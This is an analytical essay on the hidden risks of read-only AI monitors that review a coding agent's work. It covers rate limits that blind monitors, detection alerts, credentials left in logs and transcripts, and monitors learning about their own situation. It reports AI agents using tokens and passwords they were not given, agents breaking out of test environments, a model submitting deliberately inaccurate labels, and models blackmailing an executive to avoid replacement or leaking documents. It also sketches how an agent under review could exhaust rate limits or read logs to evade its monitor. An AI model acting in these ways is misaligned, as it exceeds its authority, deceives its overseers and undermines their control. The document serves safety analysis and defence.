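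Separate limits for reads and changes do not fully protect changes from heavy reading, because a program usually has to read before it can make a change. Microsoft describes customers who could not delete a cluster because their subscription had used up its allowance of read requests. Harness' *Facing Throttling Issues when Deploying Cloud Services* reports similar trouble with Spinnaker, a deployment system, when other services often query the same Amazon interfaces. Throttling may only delay a deployment, but AWS's *Managing and monitoring API throttling in your workloads* warns that too much can make jobs fail.

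### How throttling blinds the monitor

Throttling also stops a monitor from seeing what it is supposed to check. When SolarWinds' monitoring platform reaches Azure's read limit, it shows the affected machine's status as "N/A" until it can query the machine again, according to SolarWinds' *Azure throttling*. Other applications' requests may count towards the same limit, so a program unrelated to monitoring can cause the gap. Broadcom's *Best practices for Azure Monitoring and ARM Throttling* describes incorrect measurements as well as missing ones. Even simple scripts that check Amazon data-processing clusters once a minute can hit limits, according to AWS's *How do I prevent "rate exceeded" ThrottlingException errors when I run monitoring*.

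Operators can see that data is missing when a monitor returns "N/A", but they can more easily mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Trend Micro's *Troubleshooting options for performance issues* says that the company's security scanner can continue with partial lists of a customer's resources. This is reasonable for a scanner that will run again later, but suppose the web shop's monitor has to confirm that all 100 machines run the new version. If throttling cuts the list to 60 machines and the monitor does not detect this, it may approve a deployment that failed on the other 40.

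The agent under review could cause such a gap on purpose. If it uses the same account as the monitor, its requests count towards the same limit, so it could use up the limit while the monitor is checking its work. This is hypothetical, but a monitor still needs a way to report that it could not check a claim. The operator's system should not treat that report as approval, because the agent could then avoid scrutiny by using up the limit.

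### Long database queries

A single read can delay other work even when no rate limit applies. In PostgreSQL, a query places a lock on each table it reads. The lock conflicts only with operations that need exclusive access to the table, such as adding a column. Other programs can still read the table or add rows.

Suppose the web shop's monitor starts a ten-minute search through a year of orders. A minute later, the coding agent's deployment script tries to add a column to the orders table and has to wait for the search to finish. The checkout page then tries to read an order. Its request is compatible with the monitor's lock but not with the lock the script is waiting for, so PostgreSQL makes it wait behind the script. The checkout page is stuck for up to nine minutes, although the monitor has only read data and the script has not yet changed anything.

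This coincidence is more likely than it may seem, because a monitor starts work when an agent makes a change. Administrators can prevent the worst effects by limiting how long a query may run or how long a script may wait for a lock. PostgreSQL also keeps the old versions of changed rows for as long as an open query might need them, so a busy table can grow and slow down during a monitor's long read. The same limits reduce this problem.

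### What language models add

An administrator can estimate the load from ordinary monitoring software in advance, but the number of requests a language model makes depends on the case and on what its earlier requests return.

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 attempt 22 tasks twice each. Each task combined data from two databases. The model made an average of 12.67 database queries per attempt, about 7 of which only explored which tables and columns existed. With hints about where to find the data, the average fell to 10.38.

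Much of this work is repetitive. In another test, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each question 50 times and broke the queries into their component operations. Distinct operations often made up less than 10–20% of the total, so a database could save work by sharing results between attempts. But success rates also rose by 14–70% as models made more attempts or took more steps, just as extra turns helped in *AJ-Bench*. An operator who ran five monitors on each case and took the majority verdict would generate about 63 queries per case at o3's average, many of them duplicates.

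These exploratory queries are usually small, but databases handle large numbers of them poorly. According to *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025), each query may access a different table, so a database cannot predict from one query how many resources the next will need.

An ordinary program can wait before it repeats a refused request, but a language model may try another query or another tool instead. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, that tried to download a Python installer with a Windows program called certutil. When security software blocked the download, the agent tried several variations and then a different program, which the software also blocked. A monitor that reacted to throttling in the same way would add to the load that caused the throttling.

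The experience of GitHub, a code-sharing site, suggests how much agents can add to demand on a shared service. GitHub (2026) reported nine incidents in May 2026 that degraded its services, and attributed its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. It began work to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. This growth includes new code and other changes as well as reads, and GitHub blamed two incidents in April on a software fault and a probable botnet attack, not on excessive reads by agents.

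### Detection rules that match reads

Security teams search their logs with detection rules, which describe patterns of activity that suggest an intruder. Intruders usually explore a system before they change anything, so many of these rules match reads.

Elastic's *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* is a rule for nodes/proxy, the permission that allowed monitoring tools to run commands. Every five minutes, it searches the cluster's audit log for requests sent to a kubelet through the API server. It skips requests for metrics and health checks, which ordinary monitoring tools send constantly, and requests from accounts that belong to Kubernetes or the cloud provider. It misses requests sent directly to the kubelet because the audit log does not contain them.

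A monitor that used this route to read container logs would trigger the rule. According to Elastic's guidance, such a request may be a search for leaked credentials. If the monitor listed the pods on a node instead, a security team following the guidance would assume that an attacker had obtained every secret in the pods' settings and would replace the affected passwords and keys. This could take hours, even though the read was harmless.

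AI agents already set off rules that security companies wrote to detect intruders. Sophos examined a week of alerts from June 2026 that coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines. Rules about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which its software blocked an agent, counted by machine. Sophos considered one command suspicious enough to bring in an analyst, but the command only listed the credentials stored in Windows. Sophos concluded that rules that had fired almost exclusively on attacks now also fire on harmless agents, though it described the data as a first look.

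Heavy reading can raise an alert even when the data is harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud identity reached a throttling API rate* describes a rule that fires when an identity makes enough requests to hit a rate limit, which the company treats as a possible denial-of-service attack. After an outage, Render began to watch for expensive list requests from unexpected sources, and a new AI monitor could easily look like such a source.

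### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential or file that a security team plants to raise an alert when it is opened or used. A monitor is far more likely to set off an alert on opening than one on use. For example, if the web shop plants a fake password in a configuration file, the monitor may open the file while checking a code change. That would set off an alert on opening, but an alert on use would fire only if someone tried to log in with the password.

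Microsoft describes the honeytokens in its security product Defender for Identity as decoy accounts that raise an alert when someone logs in as one of them. In November 2022, the alerts also began to fire when a program just looked up a decoy account in a company's directory. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, DefenderAdmin (2022) reported lookups from about 185 computers and no sign of an attack. Previously, the alert had appeared only during planned security tests and had been accurate. The administrator eventually removed the decoy account from the product's settings because it was no longer useful.

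Another administrator in the discussion counted 475 alerts for lookups and 20 for logins. Ordinary software caused many such lookups. A reply in *Honeytoken alerts FP* blamed vulnerability scanners and management tools, and Liongard, which makes computer inventory software, confirmed that its routine data collection set off one of the alerts. In *MC797115* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would retire the alert for one of the two lookup methods on 30 June 2024 and suggested that customers write their own searches instead.

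Alerts on opening still have an advantage, since they can expose an intruder who has copied a password but not yet used it. But where AI monitors read widely, alerts on use will produce fewer false alarms. They would also reveal a monitor that tried to log in with a password it had found.

### False alarms and the exemption dilemma

Even if a detection rule rarely matches harmless reads, a large number of reads can produce enough false alerts to make real attacks hard to find. In an invented example, a company's monitors make 50,000 reads a day and 0.1% of them match the rule, producing 50 false alerts a day, or 350 a week. If intruders cause 2 real alerts in the same week, only one alert in 176 is real. Investigating the false alerts at ten minutes each would take 58 hours, more than one person's working week. For one alert in ten to be real, the rule could match no more than about 0.005%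 of the monitors' reads.

Exempting the monitor's account from the rule removes the 350 false alerts, but it also removes any alert about misuse of that account. An intruder who stole the account's credentials, as has happened with ordinary monitoring tools, could then read widely without raising an alert, and so could a monitor following an instruction planted in a log. The exemption also makes the account more attractive to steal.

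Exemptions can be broader than the people who rely on them realise. Elastic's guidance lists a request for the kubelet's configuration as a possible sign of an attacker, but its rule skips every request whose address contains the name of that configuration page. The rule also exempts all service accounts in kube-system, the part of a cluster meant for Kubernetes' own components. A monitor installed there would be exempt even if nobody had decided to exempt it.

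A Microsoft employee in the honeytoken discussion proposed a narrower exemption, in which administrators would exclude only the computers known to make harmless lookups. The same lookup from any other computer would still raise an alert. This would catch a thief who used the monitor's credentials from another machine, but not a monitor that misbehaved on its own machine. Elastic describes a similar problem with coding agents, which are trusted programs but can start commands that look like an attack.

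An administrator could also exempt only the exact requests the monitor needs, though no fixed list will cover every request a language model may make. A security team can instead keep the records without raising alerts and search them later, as Microsoft suggested for honeytokens. The records would provide evidence of misuse, but the team may find it too late to stop the misuse.

### What access logs reveal to the agent under review

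Those records create another problem if the agent under review can read them. The Kubernetes audit log that Elastic's rule searches shows which account made a request, where it came from and what the account requested. Coding agents often have access to logs because they need them to find errors. The web shop's agent could learn from the monitor's entries that the monitor always checks the last hour of the checkout log but never opens the payment service, or that its checks begin two minutes after each report.

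An agent may be able to detect a monitor even without access to the logs. Azure's responses include the number of read requests remaining. If the monitor and the agent share an identity, the agent could see this number fall faster than its own requests explain and infer that something else is reading. Separate identities remove that clue, but the agent can still learn what the monitor checks if it can read the logs of the monitor's requests.

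## Secrets and credentials in what a monitor reads

A monitor that changes nothing and slows nobody down still gains information from what it reads. The third premise in the case that read-only access is harmless is that this information does no harm unless the monitor can also write or send. Passwords are the most direct test of that premise. A secret is data whose value depends on few parties knowing it, such as a password or a private key. A credential is a secret that lets whoever holds it act as an account.

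Reading a credential can lead to harm in three ways. The monitor may use the credential, an attacker may steal it from the monitor, or copies may stay in the monitor's records long after the review is finished. Most of the evidence comes from agents that were doing ordinary work or taking security tests, and some comes from companies that sell protection against leaked secrets.

### Where secrets lie

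Many companies keep credentials in a vault, a service that stores them in encrypted form and releases them to approved programs. Copies still end up elsewhere, because programs have to use the credentials and people have to repair the programs. HashiCorp's *Integrating secret hygiene into AI and ML workflows* lists places where copies turn up: source code, logs, monitoring dashboards, help desk tickets, internal documentation and the notebooks where analysts try out code. HashiCorp sells vault software. Its list concerns data that businesses use to train and prompt language models, but a monitor has reason to read almost all of the same material.

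| Material | What the web shop's monitor might check there | How a credential gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Whether the agent changed only the timeout | A developer writes the database password a few lines below the timeout |
| Environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) | Which settings the running program uses | Operators often pass credentials to programs this way |
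| Commit history (the saved earlier versions of the code) | What the agent changed | A developer deletes a key from the current version but not from earlier ones |
| Logs | Whether errors fell | A program prints all its settings, or the full text of a failed request |
| Support tickets | Whether customers still report the fault | A customer or engineer pastes a password into a message |

Secrets in commit history are easy to overlook. Git, the program most developers use to track code, saves a snapshot at each commit. If a developer removes a password in one commit, the previous commit still contains it, and the password works until someone revokes it. A monitor reads this history when it compares an agent's change with earlier versions of a file.

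GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. More than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. Both figures describe public code. A company's private code and logs may contain fewer secrets, or they may contain more if developers take less care where they don't expect strangers to look.

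Some systems withhold credentials from readers. Kubernetes' built-in viewer role cannot read the secrets stored in a cluster, because a reader could use them to act as other accounts. But the same role can read container logs, and Kubernetes does not check whether a program has printed a password in them.

### Effective authority

An administrator who wants to know what a monitor could do therefore has to look beyond its role. A monitor's effective authority is everything it can do, including what it can do with credentials it is able to read. The administrator can work it out in four steps:

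1. List the permissions that the monitor's role grants.
2. Find every credential that someone with those permissions can read.
3. Add the permissions of the account behind each of those credentials.
4. Go back to step 2 with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing.

In symbols, let P₀ be the granted permissions, C(P) the set of credentials that someone with permissions P can read, and G(c) the permissions that credential c gives its holder. Each round computes

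Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ (every G(c) for c in C(Pₙ)),

and the effective authority is the first Pₙ that the next round leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call such a result a closure. The procedure always ends, because the list never shrinks and a company has only a finite number of permissions to add.

Suppose the web shop's deployment script fails, and the coding agent switches on detailed logging to find out why. The script then prints all its environment variables to the log. One of them is a deployment token, a string of characters that the script uses instead of a password.

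| Round | Credential within reach | Where it lies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Reading code, logs and the state of the cluster (the viewer role) |
| 1 | Deployment token | A line in the deployment log | Releasing any version of the checkout service, and reading the service's stored secrets |
| 2 | Password for the orders database | The service's stored secrets | Reading and changing customers' orders |
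| 3 | None that is new | – | Nothing, so the procedure stops |

The company gave the monitor a read-only role, but after two rounds the monitor has the effective authority to replace the checkout page and alter orders. The agent under review widened that authority by turning on a logging option. An administrator who inspected the role before and after would have found the same permissions.

The procedure gives an upper limit, because the monitor also needs a tool that can present the credential. A monitor that can only search logs may read the deployment token but cannot send it to the deployment system. A monitor with a shell usually can, so a shell that the company provided for reading also lets the monitor write once it holds a token. The credential must also still work. If the deployment token expires after an hour, a monitor that reads the log the next morning cannot use it.

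Every employee who can search the logs has the same effective authority as a monitor that reads them, and companies accepted this long before they had AI monitors. But an employee usually looks for one error and stops, while a monitor may read the log of every deployment.

Attackers have already followed such a chain with an AI agent. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, the agent started with only the access that any GitHub visitor has. It found an application's credential in public code and signed in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from a vault. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers using ARTEX in this way have stolen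 storage keys, keys for AI services and secrets from vaults. Each of these could start another chain.

### Secrets that turn up during a review

A monitor that checks a timeout setting has no obvious reason to look for passwords, but GitGuardian's researchers tested whether an agent would look for them anyway. They planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in the commit history or on side branches, which are parallel versions of the code. They then ran a build of ARTEX with no dedicated tool for finding secrets, so the agent had to rely on everyday developer commands. In some prompts, the researchers told the agent to look for exposed secrets. In others, they asked only for an assessment of the repository's security posture, meaning how well its owners had protected it.

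In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. It also recovered an Amazon key that a later commit had removed. The agent declined to use what it found, so the test measures only discovery.

GitGuardian does not name the model, give the number of runs, or say how often the agent failed to investigate. The company also sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Agents in ARTEX, an attack tool, may search for credentials because the framework sets them up to attack. A monitor's prompt would normally direct it to a different task, although a request to assess the security of a code change is close to the prompt in the test.

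NordLayer, another security vendor, found a case that more closely resembles a monitor's work. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed code changes, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one credential, a GitLab access token. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

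The assistant did not find the file in a fresh copy of the project. It then retrieved all the environment variables on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It recognised what it had done and advised the engineer to replace the credentials.

This single incident at one company doesn't show how often assistants do this, but it does show how a reviewer with a legitimate need for one token can end up with everything stored beside it. The repetition also matters because, according to Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, agents do not retain rules between sessions, so a monitor that starts each case afresh could read the same file every time.

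### Models that used credentials they had read

The model in GitGuardian's test left the credentials alone, but other models have not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases from before the model's release, when staff were trying out versions of it on everyday work.

In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub (a proposal to merge code). The model was not logged in and could have asked the user to log in, but it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, and used it. It was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

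In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to ask a chatbot its question in a public Slack channel, so the message appeared under the user's name. Anthropic notes that the user had intentionally given the model broad permissions.

The Slack case is more relevant to monitors because the model was only trying to look something up when it used the token, and this led it to post a message as somebody else. A monitor also needs information and will sometimes lack a tool for getting it.

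Blocking one tool does little to protect data that a model can still reach with a token. In another NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection blocked an AI assistant from accessing internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new token provided another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

Anthropic also used a monitor based on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of what the new model did in internal coding work. The monitor found occasional further cases of aggressive token gathering, for which Anthropic gives no rate, but nothing worse. Anthropic considered the new model about as trustworthy as its predecessor overall and found that instructions could correct some of its excess initiative in coding.

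An early version of Opus 4.6 went further in January 2026, during a security exercise that the company Irregular had built for Anthropic. Irregular told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled its assigned target and tried to give up, but a flaw in the exercise prevented it from stopping. It then entered a real system belonging to an outside organisation, retrieved a password stored there and used it to gain administrator access. With that access, it collected more credentials, changed account settings and read one person's private information, stopping only when its computing budget ran out.

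The model apparently did not treat any of this as theft. Anthropic found that 87% of the model's reasoning described the systems as part of the exercise, while 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party. The model never questioned whether it had permission. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that Anthropic found the same two problems, to varying degrees, in this incident and three earlier ones. Claude discounted or misread evidence that it was on the live internet, and it was willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task.

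A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents got out of an isolated environment where the company was testing its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own research systems used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a vault.

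The steps of the Hugging Face intrusion correspond to several rounds of the procedure for effective authority. Through their access to production servers, the agents reached secrets stored in a cluster, including a key for Hugging Face's private network. They used that network to get past a barrier around the company's source code. They also exploited software flaws, so the damage was not due to credentials alone.

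One agent in the same incident got much less from a credential. It obtained a temporary credential for a single machine, which let it read information about that machine and the pod running there. The cluster denied its requests for wider lists and for the cluster's secrets. The account behind the credential had few permissions, so the chain ended after one round.

### Theft from the monitor

An attacker can steal credentials through a monitor that never misuses them itself. An intruder who takes over the monitor's account gets all of the monitor's effective authority. The model's reluctance to use passwords offers no protection, because the intruder can search the logs without involving the model.

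Before the web shop installed its monitor, an intruder would have needed separate access to the code repository, the log store and the cluster. The monitor's viewer role now covers all three. A broad read-only account therefore saves an intruder much of the work of finding credentials, even if the account can't change anything.

The monitor also needs its own credentials to log in to the systems it inspects. Anyone who can read those credentials, possibly including the agent under review, gains the access they grant. For example, if the web shop stores the monitor's log-in token in the deployment system's settings, the coding agent may be able to read it and add the monitor's access to its own.

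Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when the agents read the 956 secrets, which included sensor credentials for the cybersecurity tool monitoring the research systems. From OpenAI's description, the tool seems to be an ordinary security product rather than an AI monitor. It had raised an alert about unusual activity 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets, and responders began to stop the tests almost three hours after the reading. OpenAI's timeline lists no use of the sensor credentials and includes no explanation of what someone holding them could do.

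Theft of this kind is hard to spot. GitGuardian points out that a sign-in with a valid credential looks like an application doing its normal work, while many alerts trigger on repeated failures. A company may also have little time to respond. The FBI reported that some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

A thief may not need access to the monitor's account to steal a password. If the monitor flags a log line because it contains a password and quotes that line in its written reasons, anyone who receives the verdict also receives the password.

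### Copies in the monitor's records

A language model works from its context, the text it receives with each request. When a monitor runs on a provider's model, its software usually resends the context at every step, including the results of earlier reads. If the monitor opens a configuration file containing a password at the third of twelve steps, the provider receives that password in each of the nine remaining requests.

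Copies can then stay in several places. The provider may keep requests for a time, and the company will probably save the monitor's transcripts so that its staff can check the verdicts. Some monitors may also write notes for later cases. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) warns that once an AI tool has read a secret, the secret may end up at a model provider, in a log or in a cache. The GitGuardian product it describes can block a prompt or command that contains a secret. If a secret appears only in the result of a command, the product can notify the user but cannot undo the read.

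Copies of the password build up quickly. If the web shop's monitor checks 40 changes a day, opens the same configuration file each time, and keeps its transcripts for 90 days, the company will have 40 × 90 = 3,600 transcripts containing the password by the end of that period. Removing the password from the configuration file doesn't remove it from the transcripts. The company can make every copy useless by replacing the password, but it first has to realise that the password needs replacing.

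GitGuardian claims that coding agents routinely leave copies of secrets in log files, command histories and the caches of programming tools. The claim comes from a product announcement, *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026), which gives no measurements to support it.

Another vendor, Apiiro, measured one such leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for approval before it runs most commands. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code writes a rule into a settings file. If the rule records the exact command, it also records any password in that command. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public code on GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of them (1,122) held at least one real secret. Those files contained 1,379 different secrets,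 more than a third of which opened a database directly. When Apiiro added older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved transcripts, the total rose to 2,539.

Apiiro did not try the credentials, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He also argued that users must have added the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it. This explanation seems incomplete. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude was credited as co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The instruction to ignore the file also applies only on the developer's own machine and isn't copied with the project.

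Monitors usually work without a person approving each command, so this settings file may not affect them. But Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and handoff notes, and a monitor could keep similar records. Such records are hard to clean because scanners miss many secrets. Of the 1,122 files with a secret, one widely used scanner flagged 564, another flagged 643, and both missed 215. These scanners look for known key formats, while a password typed into a command can look like any other word. A company that uses the same scanners to redact what its monitor reads would miss many of the same passwords.

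Old copies of secrets can also undo a repair. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents left key material and code for forging credentials in a readable part of a shared software store. On 19 July, during a separate test, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to create a new administrator credential without repeating the original break-in.

The web shop's transcripts could have the same effect. Anyone who can read them can read the passwords in them, so an auditor, or another AI model that checks the monitor, can effectively do whatever those passwords allow. Staff who would never be given access to the orders database may get it through the records of a read-only monitor.

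### How far the evidence applies to monitors

None of the models in these cases was a monitor. This matters least for copies, because software that runs a monitor sends and stores text in much the same way as software that runs a coding agent. It also matters little for theft, which depends on what the account can read and how well the company protects the account. It could matter more for misuse, because a monitor could behave quite differently from the agents that caused trouble.

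OpenAI ran the two security tests without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews it uses as safeguards in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. After the incident, it measured how often models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, restoring the software and instructions from its products could cut that rate to less than 1% of the original. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

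These are OpenAI's own results, and they may not apply to a monitor. A company that builds a monitor often writes its own prompt and surrounding software, so it may leave out the instructions that made the difference. The GitHub and Slack cases are harder to dismiss because they happened in everyday work. They involved versions of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not yet released, but they did not depend on a configuration mistake that let the model out of a test.

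The cases where models used credentials all involved blocked tasks. The Opus 4.6 versions had no GitHub login and no search tool for the knowledge base, and the model in the January exercise had lost its target. At OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they improvised during the incident. OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

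The model in January tried to give up on its blocked task and could not. A monitor can stop more easily, because it can report that it could not check a claim. If the web shop accepts "could not check" as an answer, its monitor has less reason to use a token to get past the block. It has more reason to do so if the prompt demands that it settle every claim, or if the company treats unfinished checks as failures. Monitors will meet blocked tasks fairly often, because access rules and rate limits can both stop them from reading what they need.

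The monitor's purpose may also help, since a model that looks for misbehaviour may be more likely to flag a stray password than to use it. But the same purpose may give a careful monitor a reason that other agents don't have to log in with a token it finds in a log. Logging in is the surest way to check whether the token still works, and a live token is a serious leak while an expired one is not. Among security companies, GitGuardian tries out secrets to see whether they are valid, while Apiiro chose not to. A monitor without clear instructions could reasonably treat a test log-in as part of its job, much as the model in January mistook an outside system for part of the exercise.

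Such behaviour may be very rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100 million transcripts. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and missed the January incident. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the known four, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The figure is weak evidence about monitors, however. Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to outside systems, so a model that used a colleague's token without permission inside a company would not count. Most of the 481 million transcripts also probably contained no usable credential for the model to misuse. An operator needs to know how often a model that has read a working credential uses it without permission. Nobody appears to have published that rate for a monitor. A company could estimate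 the rate for its own monitor by planting honeytokens in test cases and counting the attempts to log in with them.

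## What a monitor learns about its own situation

Some facts matter only because the monitor is the one reading them, unlike a stolen password, which anyone can use. For example, the web shop's code repository may contain the monitor's own prompt, and a planning document may give the date when a newer model will replace the monitor. Such facts add to a model's situational awareness, which is its knowledge of what it is, where it runs, who watches it and whether someone is testing it.

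The date of a monitor's replacement would be useless to a thief. It can cause harm only if the monitor is disposed to act on it, for instance by approving changes that would delay the replacement. An administrator can work out a monitor's effective authority from a list of its permissions and credentials, but not what the monitor will do once it knows it is about to be replaced.

### What ordinary reads reveal

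The web shop's monitor could come across many facts about itself while doing its job. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Material | Why the monitor reads it | What it may learn about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | To compare a change with the agent's report | Its own instructions, and the score at which a case goes to a person |
| Test folders | To check that the agent ran its tests | Which cases staff planted to test the monitor |
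| Support tickets | To see whether anyone approved a change | Who reviews its verdicts, and how often |
| Team messages | To find out what the agent was supposed to do | Plans to replace the monitor or the agent under review |
| Pipeline documentation | To find out where the agent's output goes | What the company does with the monitor's verdicts |

None of this material contains a credential, so a scanner that removes passwords would leave it all in place.

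The scenario in the last row has occurred in a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to label records of other models' behaviour. The model read the documentation of the system that would use the labels, realised that accurate labels would train future models not to refuse certain requests, and then submitted inaccurate ones.

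### The argument about test results

Companies usually test a monitor before they rely on it. The main worry about situational awareness is that it makes those tests less informative:

1. Ordinary reads reveal facts about the monitor's situation.
2. A capable model can infer from such facts whether someone is testing or watching it.
3. Some models act differently when they infer this.
4. Test results may therefore overstate how well the monitor behaves in use.

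*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and concludes that no test before deployment can detect a model that behaves correctly during evaluation and misbehaves only afterwards. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that such models exist. A real model might mistake a test for real work, or recognise the test and misbehave anyway, both of which happened in the best-known experiments on the subject.

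### Models that read company email

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* examined how models behave when they learn damaging facts from email they are allowed to read. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 oversaw email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system with different goals, and that he was having an affair. It then sent him a message hinting that it would use the affair against him unless he stopped the replacement.

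The model learned both facts through permitted reads. A monitor that can only return verdicts could not have sent the message, but it would have learned the same facts.

Anthropic then compared 16 models, running each 100 times per condition. It gave the models the emails as text instead of having them search a mailbox, so the results show what models do with such facts, not how often models would find them. In a second scenario, a competitor asked the model for confidential defence blueprints. The table shows eight of the models.

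| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking documents: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

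When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked a document, in one run out of 100. Reading damaging facts was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour without a reason to use them, and in these scenarios the same emails supplied that reason.

Telling Opus 4 not to misbehave helped only partly. When both the threat and the conflict were present, direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

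### When the model said the situation was real

Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the model described the situation as an evaluation 324 times and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It described the situation as real 107 times and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those runs. In the other 69 runs, it did not commit to either answer.

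This large gap supports the third premise but does not prove that the model's belief caused the difference. Anthropic did not assign the belief, so whatever led the model to write "real" may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

If the belief did cause the difference, a simple calculation shows how reading could distort a test. Let p be the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, t its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and r its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The rate that testers measure is

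p × t + (1 − p) × r.

With Opus 4's figures, t is 6.5% and r is 55.1%. If the model recognises half of the tests, testers measure a rate of 30.8%. If it then finds the folder that lists the planted cases and recognises all of them, they measure 6.5%. Reading the folder makes the model look nearly five times safer, but its rate in use stays at 55.1% as long as it believes real work is real.

These figures come from a scenario built to provoke misbehaviour, so an ordinary monitor's rates should be far lower. But the same distortion occurs whatever the rate, if the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

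### Can models recognise a test?

All 500 runs were tests, so Opus 4 was wrong each of the 107 times it wrote that the situation was real. Newer models seem better at recognizing tests. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the company's blackmail scenario and two similar ones, because the model often wrote that it was in a test.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell evaluations from real use even when it does not mention the difference. He predicts that later models will get better at this and mention it less.

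For Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers scored real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, and simulated sessions based on real ones, by how strongly the activations resembled those the model produces when a prompt tells it that it is in a test. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored no higher than the median real session. That figure would have been about 50% if the two kinds had scored alike, so the activations differed even when tests were modelled on real work. Tests other than coding sessions were much easier to distinguish.

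Anthropic also sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's training. In about 5% of them, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model was thinking about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary and does not trust the exact rate.

The models in these studies had to guess from the style and content of a task whether it was a test, but a monitor that can open a list of planted cases can check whether a case is on it.

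### Suppressing the awareness of a test

To find out whether awareness of a test changes behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6 in four steps:

1. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary situation, and recorded its activations.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference gave them a pattern associated with being in a test.
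3. They weakened this pattern inside the model while it worked through various scenarios.
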